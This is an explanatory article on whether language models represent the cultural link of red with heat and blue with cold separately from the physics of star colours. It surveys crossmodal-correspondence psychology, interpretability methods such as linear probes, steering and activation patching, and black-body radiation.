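# How language models represent cultural associations alongside conflicting physical facts

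## Associations, facts and the methods for reading a model's internals

A red star is cooler than a blue star, but taps, weather maps and ordinary English associate red with heat and blue with cold. People who know the astronomy still use the everyday association. A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing, which includes both pairings. Researchers who study cultural associations in these models want to know whether a model represents the two separately, and whether someone examining its internals can tell which one they have found.

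An association is a link between two concepts that makes one bring up the other. The idea is old in psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes thoughts of X and Y that arise together because they have occurred together before. An association is not a claim, so when "bread" brings up "butter", the link between them is neither true nor false.

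A belief makes a claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, someone who believes that the earth moves has a belief with that content, and the belief is true if the earth moves. A fact is something that is the case, and a physical fact is the case whatever people say or do about it. When applied to a language model, "holds true" means only that some internal state separates a claim from claims the model treats as false, and that the model's answers depend on that state. This leaves open whether models have minds.

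A cultural convention is a shared practice of pairing two things that holds because people expect each other to follow it. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem, where people gain by coordinating and can do so in more than one way. Everyone conforms and expects the others to conform, and everyone would have followed a different regularity if the others had. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes Lewis's account as arguably the received view.

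Plumbers and householders have a problem of this kind with taps. Marking hot taps blue would also have solved it, though perhaps not quite as easily, since embers and heated iron glow red. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a practice was to emerge. By that measure, marking hot taps red is probably less arbitrary than driving on the right.

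Conventions also make some sentences true. A banknote really has value because of what people do, and "the red tap is the hot one" is true in most bathrooms because people follow a convention. A model that completes that sentence with "hot" has made no mistake about physics. It would make one if it inferred that red things are hotter than blue things and applied this to stars, since blue stars are hotter than red ones.

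### How an association can stand to physics

What an experiment can find out depends on how the association relates to the physical world.

Physics contradicts the association between red and heat in one domain but not in others. Embers are hot and ice can look blue, but among objects that glow with their own heat, such as stars, bluer means hotter. Such cases are the most useful for testing a model because a researcher can write two questions about the same pair of colours that have opposite correct answers.

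English speakers associate sadness with blue, but sadness has no physical color that could conflict with this association. A model therefore can't get the physics wrong, so the only thing to check is whether it treats "sadness is blue" as a way of talking or as the same kind of statement as "the sky is blue".

Other associations partly track a real regularity. People match large objects with low sounds, and large objects do tend to sound low when struck. Because convention and physics mostly agree here, it is hard to tell which one a model's answer came from, except in cases where they differ. For example, pitch depends on tension as well as size, so a large, tight drumhead can sound higher than a small, slack one. A question about these two drums tests whether an answer draws on how drums work or only on the link between "large" and "low".

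### Where human associations come from

In psychology, a crossmodal correspondence is a pairing that many people make between qualities from different senses, such as high pitch and bright light. In *Temperature-Based Crossmodal Correspondences*, Spence (2020) sorts the explanations for these pairings into four groups.

Spence thinks the most likely explanation for many correspondences is statistical learning, in which people's perception adapts to the qualities that tend to occur together in the objects around them. The structural explanation, which goes back to the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens in 1957, is that the nervous system may code intensity in a similar way across the senses, so that a loud sound and a bright light resemble each other because both are strong. Shared words are another possible source, since English speakers call both notes and shelves "high" and both colours and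 baths "warm". Two things may also go together because they evoke the same emotion.

These accounts overlap. Spence points out that shared words may reflect regularities in the environment, in which case the linguistic and statistical explanations describe two stages of one process. He also warns that it is often hard to check whether a supposed regularity exists, or whether anyone learns it.

A model that learns only from text can easily pick up associations based on shared words. It can't learn those based on shared intensity, at least not directly, because it has no sensory signals to compare and only has what people with ears and eyes have written. (Many current models also learn from images, which gives them a more direct route.) Associations based on learned statistics or emotion fall in between, and the best evidence on how a model might learn them from text comes from people who lack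 the relevant sense.

Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, reanalysed ratings of nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold–hot and unripe–ripe, from 20 sighted people and 12 people blind from birth. The blind participants differed more from one another, but the two groups largely agreed, and both rated blue as cold. The researchers compared these ratings with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a simple program assigns to words based on the words that appear near them in text. For the cold–hot scale, they subtracted the numbers for "cold" from those for "hot" to get an axis, then measured each colour word's position along it. Positions on such axes predicted the human ratings. A shift of one standard deviation on the axis went with a shift of .68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and .46 in blind people's. Van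 Paridon and Lupyan's later analysis in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, which added 130 sighted participants, gave smaller figures of .40 and .33.

Van Paridon and Lupyan tested where in the text the link comes from by deleting sentences and retraining the embeddings. Deleting every sentence in which a colour word and one of the scale words occurred together, as in "blue with cold", changed almost nothing. Deleting sentences containing go-between words, such as "ice" for blue and cold, made the predictions substantially worse. That deletion removed 31% of the text, against 1% for the first, but the amount of text lost is unlikely to explain the difference, because a third deletion, of sentences with near-synonyms and other close neighbours, removed 80% and did less damage. They also ranked individual training sentences by how much each one moved "blue" towards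 "cold". One of the most effective described cold seaside air and its smells, and mentioned no colour.

So a program can come to link blue with cold even though hardly any sentence it reads says that blue things are cold. This matters a good deal for separating association from belief. The program is very simple, and a modern language model could do more with the same text, but a more capable model does not always match people's associations more closely. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, found that embeddings from a collection of fiction predicted people's colour associations better than the much larger GPT-4 did.

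People also seem able to learn emotional associations through language. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that colour-blind people pair colours with emotions much as others do, whether they see colour patches or only read the colour names. It attributes this mainly to language and conceptual knowledge.

Text also has limits as a source of knowledge. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models with human ratings of about 4,400 concepts and found that the models did not match people on features tied to the senses and to movement. However, *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2026) argues that a powerful enough learner can reconstruct much of the world's conceptual and causal structure from language. Text also covers the physics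 of stars, so a text-only model has material for learning both the convention and the fact. How it uses that material is a question about its internals.

### Activations, layers and probes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The numbers for one token at one layer are that token's activations at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token that might come next.

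The activations at one token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In "the red star", the model computes its activations at "red" without any information from "star", so they reflect only what "red" suggests on its own. To learn how the model represents a red star, an experimenter has to read the activations at "star" or later. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the activations at a statement's last word and the full stop after it seemed to summarise the whole statement.

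A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The weights define the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the truth direction as perpendicular to a flat surface that separates true statements from false ones, if such a surface exists.

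The easiest way to get a direction is to subtract one average from another. Suppose a model had only three activations per token (real ones have thousands). Hot things such as stoves and lava average $(3, 1, 0)$, and cold things such as glaciers average $(1, 1, 2)$. The difference of means is

$$\theta = (3,1,0) - (1,1,2) = (2, 0, -2)$$

and the midpoint between the groups is $(2,1,1)$. Now the word "red" comes along with activations $(2.5, 4, 1)$. Subtract the midpoint to get $(0.5, 3, 0)$, multiply by the weights and add:

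$$2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 3 + (-2) \times 0 = 1$$

The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns 1 into a score of about 0.73. "Red" lies on the hot side.

The experimenter has learned that the invented model carries information at "red" that resembles the information it carries at "stove". The experimenter cannot tell whether the model treats red things as physically hotter or only associates the word with heat, because the score would be 0.73 in either case. The score also doesn't show that the model uses the information, since a probe can pick up a by-product that no later layer uses.

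Researchers can also use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict the labels. Marks and Tegmark point out that if a second property's direction overlaps with the first, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference. The tilted direction may still sort the examples perfectly but no longer match the direction of the property the researcher wanted. The difference of means does not tilt in this way, but it picks up any property that happens to differ between the two groups. If most of the hot things in the training set were red, the "hot" direction would be partly a red direction, and the experiment could not answer the question about stars.

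Representational similarity analysis measures how similar each pair in a set of items is for people and for the model, then correlates the two lists. It doesn't require labelling the items or finding a direction in the model's activations. If people judge red closer to orange than to blue, and the model's activations for "red" are closer to those for "orange" than to those for "blue", the two agree on that comparison. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, used answers instead of activations, asking GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs and comparing these judgements with people's. They treat the match as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. A good match shows that two systems arrange a domain alike, but not why. Red and orange, for example, are close in hue and are also both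 considered "warm", so either could explain why a model places them together.

### Changing the activations

Lincroft and colleagues distinguish the information a model represents, which researchers can find by observing its activations, from the information it uses, which they can find by changing those activations.

Steering changes the activations along a chosen direction. In the toy model, adding $\theta$ to the average glacier gives $(1,1,2) + (2,0,-2) = (3,1,0)$, which is the average hot thing. If the model then completes "the glacier felt" with "scorching", the direction affects its output. Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, along truth directions. They took the directions from statements about cities, added them to the activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary, and measured how far the model moved towards labelling these TRUE. A score of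 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The difference-of-means direction scored .77 and the logistic-regression direction only .13, although the two kinds of probe sorted the vocabulary statements about equally well.

Steering can also mislead. The same experiment tested a direction derived from likely and unlikely text, without using any true or false statements. It was a poor probe for truth, sometimes worse than chance, but it scored .70 when used for steering. Marks and Tegmark suggest that likelihood and truth are closely correlated in the vocabulary statements, but they say they could not explain the strength of the effect. A direction that changes a model's answers about truth need not represent truth, and presumably a direction that changes its answers about temperature need not represent temperature.

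Activation patching overwrites some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In Marks and Tegmark's version, the model reads that Chicago is in Canada and has to label the statement true or false. The experimenter also runs the model on the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saves the activations, and copies them into the Chicago run one position and one layer at a time. If a copy pushes the answer towards TRUE, those activations carry something that the answer depends on.

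If a patch works, the copied activations were enough to shift the answer in that prompt. A failed patch is weaker evidence, because the model may hold the same information in several places. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared ways of measuring the effect and of altering the input, and found that the choice can change the conclusion. Some alterations may also push a model into states it never enters in normal use. A sample checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore calls for repeats with other measures, random seeds and prompts before drawing a causal conclusion.

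### Three hypotheses about red stars

If a model correctly answers that the red tap is hot and that the red star is the cooler one, its internals could still be arranged in several ways.

1. Association and fact share one direction. The model has a single hot–cold direction, "red" pushes towards the hot end of it, and knowledge about stars pushes back. The activations at "red star" then hold the sum, with nothing to mark which part came from where.
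2. Association and fact have separate directions. "Red star" scores high on conventional warmth and low on physical temperature at the same time, and later layers read whichever one the question calls for.
3. Context selects which one is active. After words about telescopes the model computes only the physical reading, and after words about bathrooms only the conventional one.

In principle, the methods above can tell these possibilities apart. With one shared direction, steering towards "hot" should change answers about taps and stars together, and a probe trained on stoves and glaciers should rate a red star as hotter than the model's answer implies. With separate directions, steering along one should barely change answers that depend on the other. Selection by context is harder to distinguish from separate directions, since in both cases the model gives the right answer in each setting.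 The two differ in what happens to the reading the model does not need. If a probe can still recover "conventionally warm" from an astronomy sentence, the model has kept both readings and selected late. If it cannot, selection probably came early, or the probe was applied in the wrong place.

Testing whether an association competes with a fact requires a fact that contradicts the association. No fact contradicts "sadness is blue", so the nearest equivalent is to test whether a truth probe, a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones, scores the sentence like an ordinary fact about colour. For the association between large things and low sounds, all three hypotheses predict much the same results except on questions about the drums.

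The answer might also differ from layer to layer. Marks and Tegmark compared statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with their negations. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the true statement and its false negation fell on the same side. In later layers, true statements fell on the same side whether or not they were negated. One possible interpretation, they suggest, is that the model first computes something like "close association" and only later something more like truth. If colours and temperatures behave the same way, a probe at an early layer would find the cultural convention and a probe at a late layer would find the physical fact, so two researchers could report opposite results from the same model.

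Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial sentences, such as statements about which country a city is in, and they say their experiments cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". The two labels agree for a sentence like "Paris is in France", which is both true and widely believed. "Red stars are hotter than blue stars" can help separate them because it is false but fits the familiar association of red with heat and blue with cold.

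## Red for hot and blue for cold, against the physics of stars

Red stars are cooler than blue ones because hotter objects give off a larger share of their radiation at shorter wavelengths. Everything above absolute zero gives off electromagnetic radiation, and an object radiates more at every wavelength as it heats up. Physicists calculate this for a black body, an ideal object that absorbs all the light falling on it, so that its glow depends only on its temperature. Stars, embers and lamp filaments are fairly close to this ideal.

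Wien's law gives the wavelength at which a black body radiates most strongly:

$$\lambda_{\text{peak}} = \frac{2{,}898{,}000\ \text{nm K}}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvins, which are Celsius degrees counted from absolute zero, so 0 °C is about 273 K. Human eyes respond to wavelengths from roughly 400 nanometres (nm), which is violet, to 700 nm, which is red. The light from a star with a 3,000 K surface peaks at 966 nm, in the infrared. The Sun's light, at about 5,800 K, peaks at 500 nm, and a 10,000 K star's light peaks at 290 nm, in the ultraviolet.

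Taken literally, these numbers would make the Sun green and hide the other two stars. *A better presentation of Planck's radiation law* (2011) objects for this reason to the usual classroom explanation, in which the peak moves from red to blue as a star gets hotter. Near the Sun's peak the spectrum is almost flat, and brightness changes by less than about 7% across the width of one rainbow colour. A star gets its colour from the slope of its spectrum across the whole visible range. Planck's law, which describes the full spectrum, gives that slope:

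$$B(\lambda, T) \propto \frac{1}{\lambda^5\left(e^{c/\lambda T}-1\right)}, \qquad c \approx 14{,}388{,}000\ \text{nm K}$$

At 3,000 K, $c/\lambda T$ is 10.66 for blue light at 450 nm and 7.38 for red light at 650 nm. The ratio of blue to red is then

$$\left(\frac{650}{450}\right)^5 \times \frac{e^{7.38}-1}{e^{10.66}-1} \approx 6.29 \times 0.0376 \approx 0.24$$

so the star gives off about four times as much red light as blue. At higher temperatures the balance tips the other way.

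| Surface temperature | Wien peak | Blue light (450 nm) divided by red light (650 nm) | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 K | 966 nm, infrared | 0.24 | reddish-orange |
| 5,800 K | 500 nm, green | 1.1 | white |
| 10,000 K | 290 nm, ultraviolet | 2.2 | blue-white |

Colour names for stars are imprecise. *Digital color codes of stars* (2021) mentions myths about the redness of "red dwarfs". A model may have learned "red dwarf" as the name of a kind of cool star, and could then answer a question about the star's temperature without using any link between colour and heat.

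### Where the convention holds and where it fails

The convention of red for hot and blue for cold holds for a glowing coal and a block of ice, since the coal is about a thousand degrees hotter. Their colours have different causes, though. The coal is red because it is hot enough to emit visible light. Ice at 0 °C also radiates, but its emission peaks near 10,600 nm, far outside the visible range. Any blue in the ice comes from daylight that has lost some of its red while passing through.

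Solids begin to glow visibly somewhere above 500 °C, and the first glow is a dull red, so red is a good warning sign in a kitchen or a forge. Apart from lightning and welding arcs, people on Earth rarely see anything hot enough to glow blue, because no known material stays solid much above 4,000 °C, and even at that temperature the glow is yellowish white. This probably helps the convention to last, since people see few counterexamples in daily life.

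The rule that red is hotter than blue fails when both objects glow. A blue-white star is hotter than an orange one, which is hotter than a glowing coal. For objects that don't glow, such as a red mug and a blue mug, colour doesn't indicate temperature.

Lamp packaging uses both the colour convention and the physics. A lamp's colour temperature is the temperature of the black body whose glow looks most like the lamp's light. Manufacturers sell yellowish lamps of about 2,700 K as "warm white" and bluish ones of about 6,500 K as "cool daylight", so the higher temperature gets the word "cool". A thermal comfort study cited by Spence likewise called 2,700 K light warm and 5,000 K light cool. In a filament lamp, the colour temperature is also roughly the temperature of the filament, but an LED sold as 6,500 K is nowhere near that hot.

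It is hard to use lamps to test whether a language model has learned the physics of colour temperature. Product descriptions pair "warm white" with 2,700 K so regularly that a model could memorise the pairing. If it then answers that the "cool" lamp has the higher colour temperature, the answer may reflect some physics or only the wording of product descriptions.

A blue gas flame is usually hotter than a yellow one from the same burner, but Wien's law doesn't explain why it is blue. A well-aired flame burns at roughly 2,200 K, and a black body at that temperature would peak near 1,300 nm and look orange. The blue comes mainly from short-lived molecular fragments, chiefly CH and C₂, that emit light at particular wavelengths while the gas burns. The yellow of a candle comes from glowing soot, which does roughly follow Planck's law. Blue is a sign that the fuel is burning completely, which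 tends to make the flame hotter. A model's answer that the blue flame is hotter "because of Wien's law" is therefore correct about the temperature but wrong about the cause.

### Which code people apply to the sky

Most people apply the color code of taps, red for hot and blue for cold, to astronomy too. *Processing Color in Astronomical Imagery* (Arcand, Watzke and colleagues, 2013) discusses a picture of the galaxy NGC 4696. In a study that used this picture, 71.4% of the non-scientists thought that red was hotter than blue. But blue stars can be tens of thousands of degrees hotter than red ones.

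Telescopes record X-rays and radio waves as brightness without colour, so image makers have to assign the colours afterwards. They usually give red to the lowest energies, green to the middle and blue to the highest, as in a rainbow. The makers of the NGC 4696 image reversed this order and coloured the hottest gas red so that the public would see it as hot. Arcand and colleagues ask whether this perpetuates a misconception.

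Some astronomical pictures complicate the idea that a model might select the physical reading, in which blue is hotter, whenever the topic is astronomy. These pictures show hot regions in red, and captions and articles correctly describe them that way. Training text about astronomy therefore contains both color codes, and the word "galaxy" alone doesn't determine which one applies.

Wrong answers about stars have more than one source. *Using Astronomical Photographs to Investigate Misconceptions about Galaxies and Spectra* (2015) describes students who judged the temperatures of three stars from their spectra. Some chose the coolest star as the hottest. A few did so because its graph was higher in the red part, which fits the convention of red for hot, but others took its jagged line as a sign of activity or pointed to its absorption lines. Counting wrong answers, whether from students or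 a language model, is therefore not enough to show that the convention caused them.

### How colour affects judgements of temperature

People seem to learn the code rather late. Spence describes a 1975 experiment by Morgan and colleagues with 12 participants each at ages 6, 12 and 18. The participants held containers at 4, 23, 35 or 45 °C and said which of four colours each one reminded them of. The six-year-olds answered more or less at random, the twelve-year-olds agreed only that hot went with red, and the eighteen-year-olds matched all four temperatures in the conventional way. The Conversation's *Is red warmer than blue*, written by one of the researchers behind a later set of experiments, adds that some African countries, which it doesn't name, mark hot with blue and cold with red. If that is right, the code on taps is a convention in Lewis's sense, because people have also coordinated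 on the opposite one.

By adulthood, people make the link quickly. *Color-temperature Correspondence* (Ho, 2015) summarises two sets of experiments that Hsin-Ni Ho and colleagues published in 2014, one in *PLoS ONE* and one in *Scientific Reports*. The *PLoS ONE* paper began with an implicit association test, which measures how readily people sort two kinds of thing with the same key. Eleven people saw red or blue patches and the words "warm" or "cold", one at a time, and sorted each by pressing one of two keys. In some blocks red shared a key with "warm", and in others with "cold". People responded faster to both colours and words when red was paired with "warm" and blue with "cold".

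The *PLoS ONE* paper also included a priming task, in which 31 people were presented with a colour and then a thermal stimulus, or the reverse, and had to identify the second as fast as they could. For 14 of them, the thermal stimuli were the words "warm" and "cold". The other 17 felt a device on the index finger at 17.3 or 34.2 °C. People identified a felt temperature as warm faster after seeing red, and as cold faster after seeing blue. Colours did not speed up the reading of the words, and neither words nor felt temperatures affected how fast people named colours.

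Ho suggests that the link runs more strongly from colour to temperature because people use colour to signal temperature and seldom the reverse. She also offers another possible explanation, that people took about 2,000 milliseconds to identify a felt temperature but only 500 to 600 to identify a colour, so a colour shown first had more time to speed up or slow down the response. The groups were small, and according to The Conversation the participants came from Japan and Australia, where taps use the same colours. The experiments show a fast association in people who grew up with the convention. The researchers did not ask them whether red things are hotter, and an astronomer, who knows that blue stars are hotter than red ones, would presumably show the same delays.

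In an experiment published in *Scientific Reports*, 12 people laid a hand on a plate covered in red or blue paper while its temperature slowly changed, and the researchers recorded the lowest temperature at which it began to feel warm. The red surface had to be about 0.5 °C hotter than the blue one, the opposite of what the association of red with heat would suggest. In a second experiment, with 11 people, the researchers projected the colour onto the hand instead, and red made things feel warmer, again by about half a degree. Hands can detect changes of 0.2 °C, so a difference of this size is large enough to feel.

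Scientific American's *Red Objects Strangely Feel Cooler to the Touch Than Blue Ones* quotes Ho's explanation that people expect a red object to be warm, so a mildly warm one falls short and feels cooler than it is. Similarly, the larger of two equally heavy objects tends to feel lighter. The expectation comes from the convention that red means hot, but it pushed people's judgement in the opposite direction. Spence thinks it is unclear which difference matters, the one between the hand and the object or the one between projected light and coloured paper. Each experiment had a dozen people, so the result would benefit from replication.

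Studies of whole rooms have found weaker effects. In *Investigating the validity of the hue-heat effect on thermal sensitivity*, Battistel, Zandonella Callegher and colleagues (2024) had 26 people spend five seconds in each of two climate chambers, kept at 23 to 25 °C, and report whether the second was warmer or colder than the first. Most did this 120 times. In half the trials the warmer chamber had red light and the cooler one blue, and in the other half the colours were swapped. The smallest difference people could reliably notice was 0.51 °C with matching colours and 0.67 °C with mismatched ones, but the difference between these thresholds was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). An earlier experiment by the same research group without coloured lights found a threshold of 0.40 °C, so the lights may mainly have distracted people.

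Sixteen people did better with matching colours and ten with mismatched ones. Battistel and colleagues found a significant effect of colour within each group, in opposite directions, but they had formed the groups based on the results, so this split proves little. One participant knew that red suggests warmth, but recognised this as only an association and corrected for it. This person said afterwards that they had suspected a trick and deliberately answered against the colour whenever the temperature was hard to judge.

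Other experiments slightly support the convention. *The rubber hand illusion induced by visual-thermal stimulation* reports that people rated red stimuli as slightly warmer than blue ones. In a study that Spence describes, 38% of 120 French coffee drinkers picked the coffee in the red cup as the warmest, and 13% picked the coffee in the blue cup. Ratings like these may reflect what people think they ought to feel. In a 1961 experiment by Berry, also in Spence's review, 25 people sat under coloured lights while the room heated up and reported when they became uncomfortably warm. The colour of the light made no difference to their reports, but they still called green and blue cool when asked afterwards to rank the colours.

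Berry's participants are probably the nearest human parallel to what researchers want to find out about models. They still expressed the association when they talked about colours, but their reports of discomfort depended on the actual heat. The touch study shows that an association can also push answers away from the convention, so researchers who test models only for shifts towards it may miss the effect.

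People seem to agree that the warmest colours are near orange and the coolest are near teal, but they agree much less about the colours in between. Manalansan, Whitehead and Webster (2025), in *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception*, asked people to rate 36 hues at three levels of lightness. Most could reliably pick out a warm–cool scale running from orangish red to greenish blue. Koenderink, van Doorn and Braun (2024), in *“Warm,” “cool,” and the colors*, asked people which of two neighbouring colours on a 12-step circle was warmer, and fewer than half followed any standard pattern. If a model is inconsistent about whether green is warmer than purple, it may just be matching people.

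### Evidence from language models

No known study has examined how a language model represents the convention that red means hot and blue means cold alongside the fact that blue stars are hotter than red ones. Nobody has shown whether models represent red taps and red stars with one shared direction, with separate directions, or with a representation selected by context.

Current models can almost certainly state that blue stars are hotter than red ones. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 80.4% on English-language astronomy questionnaires designed to catch misconceptions. That score covers all of astronomy, with no separate result for the colours of stars. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) reprints a model's answer about the light from heated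 metal. The answer states Wien's law, links shorter, bluer wavelengths to higher temperatures, and lists a faint red glow at about 530 °C. It also explains the change of colour by the movement of the spectrum's peak, a classroom shortcut that *A better presentation of Planck's radiation law* criticises.

The shortcut is possible because models learn physics from sentences. "Blue stars are hotter than red stars" is a common sentence in introductory astronomy, and a model could complete it from the wording alone, much as it completes "red hot". In that case the supposed fact would be a second association, between "blue star" and "hotter", alongside the one between "red" and "hot". A correct answer about stars doesn't rule this out or distinguish between the three arrangements.

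The convention shows up readily in what models write. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, asked three open models to describe colours given only as codes. Such a code sets the amounts of red, green and blue light: #9B081A is a lot of red with very little of the others. The descriptions of that colour included "warm, deep tone", and those of #73B7C3 included "cool light blue". No one had mentioned temperature. The models were less reliable on properties that can be calculated from the codes. Their descriptions put the lightness of the two colours at 12.7% and 84.3%, where the standard formula gives about 32% and 61%. "Warm" and "cool" evidently came from somewhere other than careful arithmetic. These are a few examples that Singh and Chopra picked to illustrate their prompts, and "warm" here is an ordinary colour word,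 so they are no evidence that the models take the dark red to be hot. (The paper itself is about how models arrange colours, pitches, emotions and tastes at each layer.)

Made-up words have no temperature, so a model's temperature rating for one can only reflect association. In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, Zhao (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rate 8,714 nonwords on nine scales, including size, brightness and temperature. The nonwords came in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "brev" and "brov", so Zhao could work out what each letter contributed to the ratings.

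Temperature was the weakest of the nine scales. Zhao then chose 54 pairs on which the models' ratings differed strongly and consistently, six for each scale, and asked 93 English speakers which word in each pair fitted better. They picked the models' choice 85.3% of the time overall, but only 55.2% of the time for temperature, where guessing would give 50%. On three of the six temperature pairs, the majority did not agree with the models. In a larger test covering all 220 letter contrasts, only two produced their biggest difference on the temperature scale, and people were again no better than chance on those. Zhao's explanation is that nothing about pronouncing a sound corresponds to temperature, whereas the mouth opens wider for some vowels, which may suggest size.

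The models' temperature ratings were still fairly consistent. When Zhao split the word pairs for each letter contrast into two halves and compared the results, the reliability was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was the lowest figure of the nine, but far above what random ratings would produce. The models had a repeatable association between letters and temperature that people mostly lacked. A researcher who finds a stable association in a model therefore still has to check that people share it before calling it a convention.

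The closest work on temperature inside a model does not involve colour. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a small open model, gemma-2-2b-it. They took 18 terms for water in different states, such as "icy water", "slush" and "steam", and every whole number of degrees from −20 to 110 °C. For each term and temperature, they took the model's mean activation on texts that expressed the concept and subtracted its mean activation on texts that did not. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures contained none of the water terms.

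They then compared steps from colder to warmer, such as the step from "icy water" to "boiling water" and the matching step from 1 °C to 100 °C. If the model had one direction for "warmer", these two steps would point the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 for steps in the same direction and 0 for steps at right angles. At the tenth layer, it averaged 0.07 between matching steps. Even among the Celsius steps alone, it was only 0.24.

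But the water steps and the Celsius steps were arranged alike. Cowley and colleagues compared them using representational similarity analysis and found a rank correlation of 0.62. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that "boiling water" might stand in for "snow", the correlation averaged 0.31, and probably none of the 5,000 shuffles reached 0.62 (p ≤ 0.0002). The model seems to represent water and thermometer readings in different places but in a similar arrangement.

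This makes the red-star question harder to test than the toy example with stoves and glaciers suggested. If steps in water and steps in degrees barely share a direction in this model, a probe trained on household objects might not detect the temperature of stars at all. A researcher who found one direction for hot taps and another for hot stars could then conclude that the model represents convention separately from physics, when it may just have a different direction for every kind of hot thing. To rule that out, they would need to show that the directions for taps and stars differ more than those for two domains where convention and physics agree, such as stoves and kettles. The result for water comes from one small model, and larger models may well have more consistent directions across domains.

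Comparing arrangements instead of directions would only partly solve the problem, because a row of evenly spaced points has the same pattern of distances from either end. The arrangement of colours from red to blue could therefore match that of star temperatures quite well whether the model put red at the cool end, as with stars, or at the hot end, as on a tap.

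## How colours and other sensations are arranged inside text-only models

Physics, human vision and language each arrange colours differently. The wavelengths of visible light form a line from violet to red. People see violet as fairly close to red, and purples, which no single wavelength produces, fill the gap between them, so people arrange hues in a circle. Languages divide that circle into named categories, but not always in the same places. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Two colours could therefore lie close together in a model's activations because of their wavelengths, their appearance or their names.

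Models that learn from text tend to arrange colours in a circle. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) gave sentences naming an object's colour to an OpenAI model that turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers. After they reduced the lists to three dimensions, the colours lay around a loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. Wavelength alone would not explain why purple joins the two ends of the spectrum. The researchers left out greyish colours, which probably helped keep the middle of the loop empty but would not produce the order.

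### Colour words compared with human vision

The CIELAB colour space describes each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared this space with how colours are arranged inside three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These models learn by filling in missing words or spotting replaced ones.

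They used a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips that people gave that name. They also put each name into simple sentences about skirts, fans and other objects that come in many colours, and averaged the model's activations. They then compared the coordinates with the activations using representational similarity analysis, scored with Kendall's τ. Given two pairs of colours at a time, τ is the share of cases where the coordinates and the activations agree on which pair is more alike, minus the share where they disagree.

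BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means it agreed with CIELAB on about 62% of these comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Raw counts of which words occur near each other scored at most 0.17, and fastText, a simple set of word embeddings, scored 0.23.

Another of their tests is probably weaker evidence than it appears. Abdou and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each chip's CIELAB coordinates from activations. For BERT, the share of variation it explained was 0.76 higher than for a map trained on shuffled coordinates. But they represented each chip by averaging the activations for its names, weighted by how many people had used each name, so human naming choices were part of the input. Eighteen arbitrary lists of numbers, averaged with the same weights, would probably have done well too. This may be why word counts scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same test.

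The models' placement of warm hues (reds, oranges and yellows) matched CIELAB better than their placement of cool ones (blues and greens). Abdou and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Gibson and colleagues, who found that people across many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool. Text might therefore say more about warm colours. However, the correlation between how hard a colour chip was to communicate and how badly the models placed it was weak, at 0.12 to 0.17.

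Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well, while those that describe many different nouns matched it better. How often a word appeared in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference. The evidence is weak because it covers only 18 words, but it suggests that sentences stating what colour things are have little effect on the layout.

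### Similarity judgements in six senses

Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of each pair of stimuli ten times, from 0 to 1, and correlated the average ratings with people's similarity judgements. GPT-4 reached r = .92 for pitch and .89 for colour, and GPT-3.5 reached .89 for loudness. The best correlations were lower for consonants (.57), taste (.54) and the timbre of instruments (.42). The consonant result is still high relative to human agreement, because the ratings from two halves of the human participants correlated at only .46.

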